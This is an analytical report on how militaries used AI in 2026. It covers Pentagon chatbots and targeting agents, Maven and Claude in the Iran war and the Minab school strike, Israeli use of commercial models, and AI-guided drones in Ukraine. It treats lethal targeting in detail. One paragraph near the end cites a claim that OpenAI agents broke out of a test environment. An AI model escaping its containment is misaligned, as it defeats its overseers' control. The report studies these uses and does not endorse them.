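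The corporal stressed that users have to proofread and fact-check everything. This seems to have been more a personal habit than an official procedure. DefenseScoop's sources said the Pentagon had issued no comprehensive guide or formal training beyond a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit decided not to use the site until someone specified which tasks it was for.

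The most specific warning came from a defense official and concerned the sources of the answers. Earlier military chatbots often searched document collections that their users had put together. On GenAI.mil, Gemini appeared to search stored web pages as well, unless the user turned that setting off. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy" and doubted that the average user would know about the setting. That is surely too strong for a task like writing a job description, and Gemini reportedly marks the passages it takes from these pages. But troops were already asking whether they should use the site for risk worksheets at rifle ranges, where an outdated safety rule from the web could get someone hurt.

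Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who works for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later reviewed the site in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. He reports that its document tool failed regularly, especially with tables, and that image generation failed a noticeable share of the time. The site couldn't produce spreadsheet files or remember earlier conversations. Schaeffer built an agent that wrote a news brief every morning, but it couldn't email the brief to anyone or search internal files.

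The missing email function is an inconvenience, as Schaeffer says, but it also means that a person has to open the brief before anyone else receives it. Users will probably want automatic delivery, and if the developers add it, they will remove this unintended check.

Pentagon leaders have mostly talked about time saved. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said some reports to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time now took five, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Staff load the source documents, and the model drafts the report. Michael didn't describe how anyone checks the drafts, and The Next Web notes that the Pentagon has disclosed no error rates. It considers such work fairly low in risk because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic. But the reviewer has to go back to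 the documents to do that, which was part of the original 200 hours of work. Congress also relies on these reports to oversee the department.

### Why user numbers and praise prove little

The Pentagon publishes user counts for GenAI.mil. The site had 80,000 users at launch and more than a million within about two months, by which time all but one of the military services had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 1.7 million users by the end of August, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave the weekly figure in its title. These counts don't all measure the same thing, since a person who logged in once in December is a "unique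 user" but not a weekly one.

The count of two million users in a week partly reflects Hegseth's order that everyone use the tools, though a number that high would be hard to explain if they were useless. It also doesn't show whether people saved time or lost it correcting bad drafts.

Officials nonetheless present usage numbers as results. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the war with Iran had settled whether the department's AI works, and that the only remaining question was how to scale it up. As evidence, Stanley cited faster targeting, but also a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in daily data consumption (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Stanley also reported that GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had been trained, or about one user in 40. In a Brennan Center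 report, Toh and Ayoub argue that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

Individual testimony has different weaknesses. People who like a tool use it more and have more to say about it, while those who avoid it, like the Air Force leader who refused to use GenAI.mil, cannot report its errors from experience. Commanders who chose a system have a reason to praise it, and anonymous critics may prefer the one it replaced. Most importantly, users can describe only the errors they noticed. Schaeffer's list includes only obvious failures, such as a missing file, and no false statements in a brief, which may have been rare or harder to notice.

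No military user of these tools has published an estimate of the errors its staff miss, though a staff could make one with little effort. For example, two officers might separately check the same 200 summaries. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The first officer caught two-thirds of the errors the second found, so the first officer's 20 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25, so about five got past both. The true number missed is probably higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

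### Agent Network

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, would bring such tools closer to decisions about targets. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its partners include Indo-Pacific, European and Southern Commands. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply technology. The announcement doesn't name the underlying models.

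The Department of War says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The agents will still influence those decisions, because they determine which developments reach the commander and in what form.

No user of Agent Network has described it publicly yet. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a defense intelligence security official outside the program who has watched other offices adopt agents. The official described enthusiasm and many opportunities, but said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

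The number of agents supports the official's worry. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000, while The Next Web reports that staff had created more than 100,000 by April. The first figure may leave out agents that people built and abandoned. At one hour per agent, reviewing 100,000 would take 50 people about a year. Most are probably customized chatbots like Schaeffer's, and few need that much attention. But Stanley's examples include agents that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Stanley said these are replacing static manuals, though a soldier who doubts an agent's answer will still need the manual.

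The software executive Vishal Sikka, whom Defense One also cites, has a more basic objection. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it will make errors on a task that needs more computation than its tokens allow, however well it is trained. This is a fair warning against asking a model to work out a complicated schedule by itself. It applies less to an agent that hands the schedule to an ordinary program, as the drone orchestrators do with flying.

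The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing, but Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that current methods can justify broad claims about such systems. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company and thinks the speed gains are real, told Defense One that the danger is a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call." The announcement promises limits on the agents and a commander who decides, but it doesn't mention a log. If the Pentagon recorded what the agents proposed, what commanders rejected and what later proved wrong, it could calculate the error rates that its users can't supply from memory.

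## Targeting software in the Iran war and other combat

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the war that followed, American forces used Maven Smart System in combat on a larger scale than ever before, Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it was using a variety of AI tools but had not named Maven as of April. Other senior officials did name Maven, saying the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

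So far, the public has learned mostly about the software's speed in the war and little about how well it performs in unexpected situations. Most of what outsiders know about errors comes from one strike on a school, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation of that strike.

### How a target moves through Maven

Some targets enter the system when a sensor detects them, such as a moving missile launcher. Others are buildings that have been listed in military records for years.

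Narrow vision models do the first step when the target is something a sensor can see. According to CSIS, they search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The user then selects the target, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time. A person picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

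| Step | Software reported to do it | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find objects in images and video | Narrow vision models | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Find patterns across many detections and help interpret the enemy's intent | Language model (Claude) | Asks questions and judges the answers |
| Search and analyze uploaded documents | Language model (Claude) | Supplies the documents |
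| Propose and rank weapons for a target | Recommendation algorithm of undisclosed type | Chooses one |
| Order the strike | None reported | Gives the order |

Claude reportedly worked after the software had detected something and before anyone ordered a strike. Manson, who has reported on the program for years, said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that language models were not finding the targets but speeding up the steps that lead to a decision. The Decoder, by contrast, wrote that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets" on the first day. Manson's version fits better with what CSIS describes. The difference may be small in practice, because a model that tells a busy officer which 50 of 1,000 detections look most urgent has a lot of influence over what the officer strikes, even if it found none of them.

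The narrower vision models had been used in combat for longer by then. Manson told Hendrix that the first versions performed badly in Somalia, where the Maven team tried them partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The software processed each video frame separately, so the boxes it drew flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using it. The team sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. Eventually an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. In early 2022 an American targeting cell in Europe used Maven to help Ukraine. Snow and tanks were new to the models, so the cell collected new images and pressed its contractors to retrain the models overnight. There is no comparable public account of anyone finding and fixing an error by Claude in combat.

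### Targets processed and targets struck

CSIS reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which it says is ten times what was possible before Maven Smart System. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists about 6,000 targets struck in the first 13 days. By April 6, the 38th day, CENTCOM's count was more than 13,000.

That is about 340 a day (13,000/38), with an average of about 460 a day over the first 13 days and 280 a day over the next 25. If software speed had been the main limit, the pace would probably have held steady or risen. Weapons and aircraft are other possible limits, since every strike needs a weapon and usually an aircraft. The White House counted about 10,200 air sorties in the 38 days, according to Martin Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury*. The supply of targets also ran down. In July the head of CENTCOM, Admiral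 Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

The best-known figures for AI's contribution count targets processed rather than strikes. According to Steckler, the speed-ups that the NGA official described raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with computer vision, and to 5,000 once Claude was added. Processing a target means taking a candidate through steps such as identifying it, fixing its location and matching it with a weapon. Many candidates are never struck, because a commander rejects them, a lawyer objects, the target moves away or no aircraft is close enough. The same launcher may also be processed, and so counted, on several days.

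If Maven had processed 5,000 targets on each of the 38 days, American forces would have struck about 7% of the 190,000 total. Nobody has said that it ran at that rate, and the official's figure may well describe capacity. But even the older figure of 1,000 a day, without Claude, is almost three times the average number of daily strikes. The language model's extra speed doesn't seem to have been necessary to supply the aircraft with enough targets, except perhaps on the opening day. It may have helped in other ways, such as giving commanders more candidates to choose from or letting a smaller staff do the same work.

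Speed matters most for targets that appear without warning. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged in real time, LatestLY reported. That is a little over 100 a day. Planners had presumably listed the other 9,000 or so beforehand, and the opening day's list in particular is one a staff can prepare before a war. Manson, who doesn't doubt that Maven played a part, pointed out that striking 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI."

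None of these figures measures accuracy. A missile that hits a school raises the count of targets struck as much as one that hits a launcher. The only public accuracy figures for Maven's vision models date from 2024 and show that they were much less accurate than human analysts. Air Force Times repeated those figures after the war began. The models have probably improved since 2024, but the Pentagon has published no newer figures, and it has published no accuracy figures for the language model's work on targets.

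Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again in Iran even with AI's help, but Cooper maintains that the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. This dispute is mostly about strategy, and better software couldn't settle it. The number of targets is a poor measure of success because it kept rising whichever side was right.

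### The school in Minab

At around 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, next to a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). According to Just Security, video and missile fragments pointed to the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was known to be using in the conflict. Just Security describes three strikes, while a United Nations fact-finding mission later counted two missiles.

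Reports of the number killed range from 156 to 182:

- O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.
- The UN mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Early American press reports, such as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave at least 175.
- Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 teachers, which makes 182, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* notes.

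The counts differ partly because of who was counting and when. The reports of 175 date from less than two weeks after the strike, when outsiders had to rely heavily on Iranian officials, and the UN mission's lower total came later. The figure 168 also seems to have changed meaning. Iranian state media used it for the children alone, while a UN communication in July, citing information it had received, used it for everyone who had died. The UN mission's count is probably the best available, because the mission investigated the strike and was not a party to the war. Every version either puts the number of children killed well over 100 or gives a total consistent with that.

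Reporters have most consistently described an old record as the cause. According to Just Security, a preliminary American inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains information on foreign military sites. The records still described the school as part of the IRGC facility. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* found that satellite images showed walls and a separate entrance added since then, and that a fair amount of information about the school was public.

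According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst saw changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note, but it never reached the people choosing targets, partly because the military's systems didn't exchange data. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own software for developing targets had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

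Semafor's sources blamed people and outdated data, and the article notes that reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt the target. That is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of the alerts, unless they were general warnings about a record's age that didn't mention a school. An officer who sees hundreds of "please re-verify" notices a day could easily start ignoring them. The investigation presumably establishes what the alerts contained and who saw them, which is a good reason to publish it.

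The claim that the military relied too much on AI comes mainly from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the internal review. In EconoTimes' summary, Maven recommended the school site, among others, for attack on the first day, and some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Target lists that had taken hours of work in earlier conflicts took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent such harm, and Hegseth cut it back sharply soon after taking office, according to NPR reporting carried by Michigan Public (2026).

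Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be right in a narrow sense. If the database listed the building as an "IRGC facility" and Maven passed that on, the software worked as designed. But Palantir's statement doesn't answer the design question of whether a targeting system should recommend a building based on a years-old record without prominently showing the record's age.

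Nobody has established that a language model played any part in the school strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that, contrary to widespread early reports, a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. According to The Next Web, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final call, but this is his opinion, not information from inside the inquiry. Since Claude was part of Maven at the time, somebody could have used it to summarize or prioritize a list that included the site. Records of what users asked the model that morning would settle the matter, if they exist and the Pentagon releases them.

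The failure might even be an argument for using language models more. Connecting a forgotten note with a target record in another system is tedious for people, and a model that could read both would probably do it well. But someone has to request that feature, and Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and therefore don't get them.

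By March 11, two American officials had told reporters that the investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the school strike, contradicting President Trump (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, and an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years, according to Egypt Independent. In July, members of Congress publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the November 3 midterm elections. By November 26, the Pentagon had still released nothing.

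The UN mission has already found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that even if nobody meant to hit a school, the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions and clearly hadn't. Comparing a new satellite image with an old one seems a very feasible precaution for a fixed building.

### Venezuela and Grok

Claude's other reported use in an American operation is even less clear. In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Toh and Ayoub write that Claude was reportedly used in the attack, and that this led to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the model. CSIS says the Pentagon used Claude through a Palantir system that the reports didn't specify, while Lawfare says Maven reportedly supported the operation. Steckler, who had both sets of reports, concluded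 that the nature of the AI's role remains unclear.

Claude may have done routine work such as translating Spanish documents or summarizing reports for planners, or it may have been used much more directly in the raid. No public information shows which. The raid's success doesn't show what Claude contributed, because the forces involved rehearse such operations intensively and might have succeeded without any language model. The Venezuela report is therefore evidence that Claude was in use on classified operations by the start of 2026, but it provides almost no evidence of how well Claude worked.

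Claude may not have been the only language model involved in the Iran war. In June the Trump administration told a federal court that xAI's Grok had helped enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). The administration was defending a data center belonging to Elon Musk, so it had a reason to present Grok as important to national security. Even so, officials rarely link a named language model to combat, and they made this statement to a court, where false statements have consequences. Neither Grok's role nor the share of the work done by each model has been disclosed.

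### Israeli use in Gaza

Israel has used AI-assisted targeting systems for years. The best known are Gospel and Lavender, which combine intelligence and recommend targets. No public account shows that either contains a language model. Reporting in 2025 described two developments that involved large general-purpose models.

In February 2025, Michael Biesecker, Sam Mednick and Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its earlier level by March 2024, five months after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and could check the text against its own targeting systems. The commercial models therefore handled language early in the process, and there was no evidence that they selected people to strike.

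Errors at that stage can still lead to targeting mistakes. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP of several that began with bad machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case the software confused the word for the grip of a grenade launcher with the word for "payment", and the people checking the translation didn't notice at first. In another, the only evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which listed students taking exams. The officer caught that mistake. These two anecdotes don't establish an error rate, but no American user has described human checks in the Iran war in as much detail.

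The Israeli military told the AP that its analysts use AI to help identify targets and then examine each one independently, together with senior officers, to comply with international law. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military and that its policies forbid using its products to harm people. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence of its technology being used to target or harm people in Gaza, but added that it can't see what customers do on their own servers. That September it cut off some services to an Israeli unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

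Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic eavesdropping agency, was building a language model trained on about 100 billion words of intercepted Palestinian calls and text messages. The unit wanted the model to understand spoken dialects, which commercial models trained mainly on written Arabic handled poorly. Training on real speech is a sensible way to reduce mistakes like the grenade launcher, and it may well have done so. It would do less to prevent mistakes like the exam list, where the text was accurate but people drew the wrong conclusion from it about a person. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that such a model makes guesses, which could end up incriminating people. The military declined to answer questions about the model and said that it uses various intelligence methods to identify and stop terrorist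 activity. It was unclear at the time whether anyone was using the model in operations.

Toh and Ayoub write that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about the identity and location of militants informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. They don't attribute those errors to language models, and older software may have produced most of them.

### What a person's approval can catch

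The American and Israeli militaries and several of their suppliers respond to these worries by saying that a person makes the decision. The case for fast software with human approval is stronger than the Minab strike suggests, because much of the work that software now does was clerical. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first chief, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it, according to CSIS.

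If software cut gathering time to a tenth, from about 582 minutes to 58, an analyst could handle the same number of targets and spend about nine hours thinking about them, or handle nearly eight times as many and think about each for as long as before. The official figures for targets processed suggest that the Pentagon has mostly chosen to process more targets.

Speed can also save lives. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat warnings to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Patricia Brennan, an Air force lieutenant colonel, reports this in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* but doesn't identify the kind of AI. A false warning makes a crew turn away unnecessarily, which is a much less serious mistake than a false target. People also make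 terrible errors without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A fair judgment of Maven would compare its rate of wrongful strikes with the rate under the old methods, and nobody has published either.

Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target and that mistakes will follow. Toh and Ayoub add that people may come to defer too readily to the software. Brennan, who views the software much more favorably, agrees that analysts have to know when to question a recommendation.

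Even officers with plenty of time can miss an error if they all rely on the same record. As an invented example, suppose that 130 targets on a list of 13,000 are wrong, and that three officers review each target and each misses a tenth of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, only one wrong target in a thousand gets past all three, so the list would probably lead to no wrongful strikes. If they all rely on the same outdated database and therefore make the same mistakes, about 13 wrong targets would get through. If the database is wrong in a way that none of them can see, all 130 would. Minab looks like this last case, except that there were warnings, which somebody apparently chose not to act on.

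Human approval is a real check only when the person has both time and information the software didn't use. By that standard, the American process looks weakest for buildings on a target list, which should have been the easiest to check. An officer deciding whether to strike a launcher on a road may have live video but only minutes to decide. For a building, planners could have ordered a new satellite image days ahead, but Semafor found it unclear whether anyone had asked for that kind of review. The process had also dropped the civilian-harm specialists, whose job was to bring in outside information.

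Lewis puts more weight on whether anyone checks the results of a strike than on who makes the decision, because a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Checking wouldn't be very hard. If investigators from outside the targeting staff took a random sample of 200 of the 13,000 strikes and found that ten had hit the wrong thing, the true share would probably be between about 2.4% and 9%, or roughly 300 to 1,200 strikes.

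## AI on drones in the war in Ukraine

Much of the AI used in the war in Ukraine runs on the weapons themselves, whereas the American military's AI in the Iran war ran mainly on strike planners' computers. Russia and Ukraine both build millions of drones a year and examine each other's wreckage, so outsiders know more about these drones than about almost any other weapons that use AI. No public report has yet shown a language model or a vision-language model running on one of them.

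People fly most of the drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. The usual small attack drone is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. One strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack.

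Staffing drone crews is a heavy demand on Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia. So far, AI has done more to raise each crew's success rate than to reduce the crew's size. AI was also rare on Ukrainian drones until recently. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

### What the onboard computer does

The most common function of AI on these drones is terminal guidance, which keeps a drone on its chosen target after the radio link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report, describes how a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law works. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch, and a red square appears around it. One algorithm then follows the truck in the picture while another flies the drone,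 and a small neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a company's drone flew itself to a moving car after the pilot let go of the controls. A module on the drone takes over for the last 500 meters. Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment typically reach 200 to 300 meters, so a pilot can lock on before the drone enters the jammed zone. At 25 meters per second, the last 500 meters take 20 seconds, and a pilot who loses the link in that time can't call off the strike.

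Target recognition comes earlier, when the software searches the picture for objects on a fixed list. ZIR System sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that recognizes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, tanks and other objects from about a kilometer away.

The remaining function is navigation without GPS, which matters most on long flights. The computer compares camera images with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position. Steckler notes that this works best at high altitude, because there are no comparable reference images for drones that fly close to the ground. A long-range Ukrainian drone may follow more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defenses. In early 2025, an operator still did most of the steering on the final approach of the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly used in up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries.

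All of this is narrow vision software, partly by choice. A Ukrainian defense ministry team called Avengers found that several small models, each trained on footage from particular drones, analyzed drone video more accurately than a single large one. That comparison dates from March 2025 or earlier, so it may not hold for current foundation models. But large models don't yet fit on small drones, and small ones are easy to retrain when the enemy adapts. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, told NPR that the AI in its drones is "very different" from the kind that powers Claude, and compared the drones to calculators.

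### From one drone in seven to three in four

The 2025 CSIS report estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At 15%, a unit needs nearly seven drones per hit on average (1/0.15), and at 75% it needs 1.3. This roughly matches the report's statement that crews now use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

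The modules are cheap enough to lower the cost of each hit. CSIS put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and Steckler's more recent figure is $300 per drone. If the drone itself costs $500, a hit costs about $3,300 without the module and about $1,100 with it.

The estimate comes from interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, not from a published count of flights. The same report gives a baseline success rate of 10–15% for most FPV missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, starts from the higher range and puts the rate with AI at around 80%. The gain is perhaps fivefold for an ordinary pilot and twofold for an expert. Either figure would be too high if it excluded drones that crashed or lost their link before the pilot found a target.

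The module probably helps new pilots more than experienced ones because it takes over the hardest part of the flight. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

### Reaching a target and identifying it

CSIS reports that crews expect a drone that "reaches" its target to land within a "reasonable radius", which usually means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weak point.

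Terminal guidance software keeps the drone pointed at the object the pilot has selected, but the pilot has to identify that object. If the pilot mistakes a plywood decoy for a howitzer, a drone with a 75% success rate has a 75% chance of hitting the decoy. The pilot may also be judging from a poor picture, because many FPV drones use low-resolution analog video.

The difference becomes more serious when the software chooses the target. Suppose a drone searches an area where one object in 50 is a military truck, and its detector flags 90% of the military trucks and 2% of everything else. Out of 1,000 objects, it would flag 18 of the 20 military trucks and about 20 of the other 980 objects, so more than half of its targets would be wrong. On a road near the front where nine objects in ten are military trucks, only about one in 400 of the same detector's targets would be wrong, so an accuracy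 figure from one place is a poor guide to how often the detector will choose the wrong target in another.

Some judgments also fall outside the classes a detector is trained to recognize. A detector can label a vehicle a minivan, but the label doesn't show whether the people inside are soldiers. A Ukrainian pilot told DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) that Helsing's HX-2 can find targets by itself but can't tell whether one is already destroyed.

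### Jamming, decoys and repairs

The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. It used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its links when it arrived in Ukraine. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years. The company's newer X10D can resist jamming and navigate without GPS, and Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones to the country. Steckler writes that other expensive American systems also struggled early on, while companies that developed and tested their drones at the front later did better.

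The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jamming often interferes with the country's own drones, too. Many crews now get around jamming without AI by flying drones that unwind a fiber-optic cable behind them, which a radio jammer can't affect.

Software also goes out of date. In 2022, the Avengers team trained its models on footage from fixed cameras beside Ukrainian highways. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, the traffic stopped and the models were no longer much use. The team had to start again with drone video, in which objects looked smaller and appeared from different angles.

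According to the 2025 CSIS report, AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but decoys also confuse the recognition software. Both are probably true at times, depending on whether the developers have already seen that kind of decoy. The Avengers team keeps a set of test images that its models never train on, including tanks hidden in bushes or under anti-drone nets. CSIS doesn't report how the models score on these images. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but that "it can make mistakes."

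### Helsing's HX-2

The HX-2 is the best-documented case of a Western AI drone performing differently in combat than on test ranges. Helsing, the German company that announced the vision-language-action project with Mistral, developed the HX-2 after an earlier drone, the HF-1. No source says that the HX-2 carries a model from that project. According to DW, the drone's software can pick out a target and, once the pilot confirms it, fly the rest of the way on its own.

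In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had stopped ordering Helsing's HX-2 drones after trials at the front. It cited a German defense presentation from November. According to the presentation, which Particle.news' *Ukraine Reportedly Pauses Orders for Helsing HX-2 Drone* summarizes, only about a quarter of launches had succeeded, jamming had cut links to operators, and some of the planned AI for navigation was missing. The German ministry said its leadership had not approved the presentation.

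The newspaper *Welt* obtained a Ukrainian document with different figures. According to Europarabct, the drone reached its target in five of 14 deployments, or 36%. Militarnyi's *German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* adds that the document attributed the misses mostly to problems with the system itself, including unstable video, rather than to Russian air defenses. Because a drone that fails to launch can't reach its target, the German and Ukrainian documents must count different sets of flights.

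Helsing (2026) called Bloomberg's report misleading. The company said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2, that the unit that tested it had asked for more than 1,000, and that Ukraine had approved it for use at the front. It said the drone had hit its targets close to 100% of the time in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It also said the Ukrainian figures covered so few flights that it was impossible to judge the drone from them.

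Helsing is partly right. With five hits in 14 flights, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%, so the HX-2 might be very poor or about as good as its predecessor. But 14 flights are enough to rule out a hit rate at the front as high as the one on the test ranges. If the true rate were 80%, the chance of five or fewer hits would be about 1 in 2,600. The drone faced jamming, bad weather and enemy fire at the front, which are conditions it is meant to work in.

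DW's reporter watched a crew operate Helsing's HX-2 drone near Pokrovsk. The motor did not start at first, and after a successful launch the crew abandoned the flight because clouds had made navigation difficult. On a later mission without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and had video of it. The unit's senior sergeant said Helsing's HF-1 had also performed badly at first but now hit more than 50% of its targets in the area, after Helsing responded to complaints. The HX-2 may well improve too. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, and didn't answer a question about its current hit rate.

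### Drones that choose for themselves

Gordon (2026) says in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, an essay in The Intercept, that armed AI agents are already escaping their armies' limits in Ukraine. The main evidence is a Russian attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Gordon compares this to OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment. ZNetwork's *Escape Velocity* reprints the essay.

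The evidence that the drone had no human pilot is good. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarizes the original investigation by the New York Times. The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing model, and flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage they examined, but no antennas. The computers were not encrypted, so the investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code for recognizing targets. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, where it looks for something like a propane tank and steers into it. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report, the drone that killed the three people crashed into a wall.

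The findings come from one side in the war, although the reporters saw and photographed computers from two similar drones. Tu.no also reports that the readable data came from drones that had not exploded, so the account of the deadly drone is partly inferred from the others.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that the Nvidia chips were the best evidence of Russian experiments with AI. The code seems to be stronger evidence. Nvidia's Jetson is the most widely used chip for AI on board drones, according to GovAI. German-designed Vector reconnaissance drones in Ukraine carry the same type, Orin, and a person stays in control of them. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the computers in Russia, but resellers offer them for a few hundred dollars.

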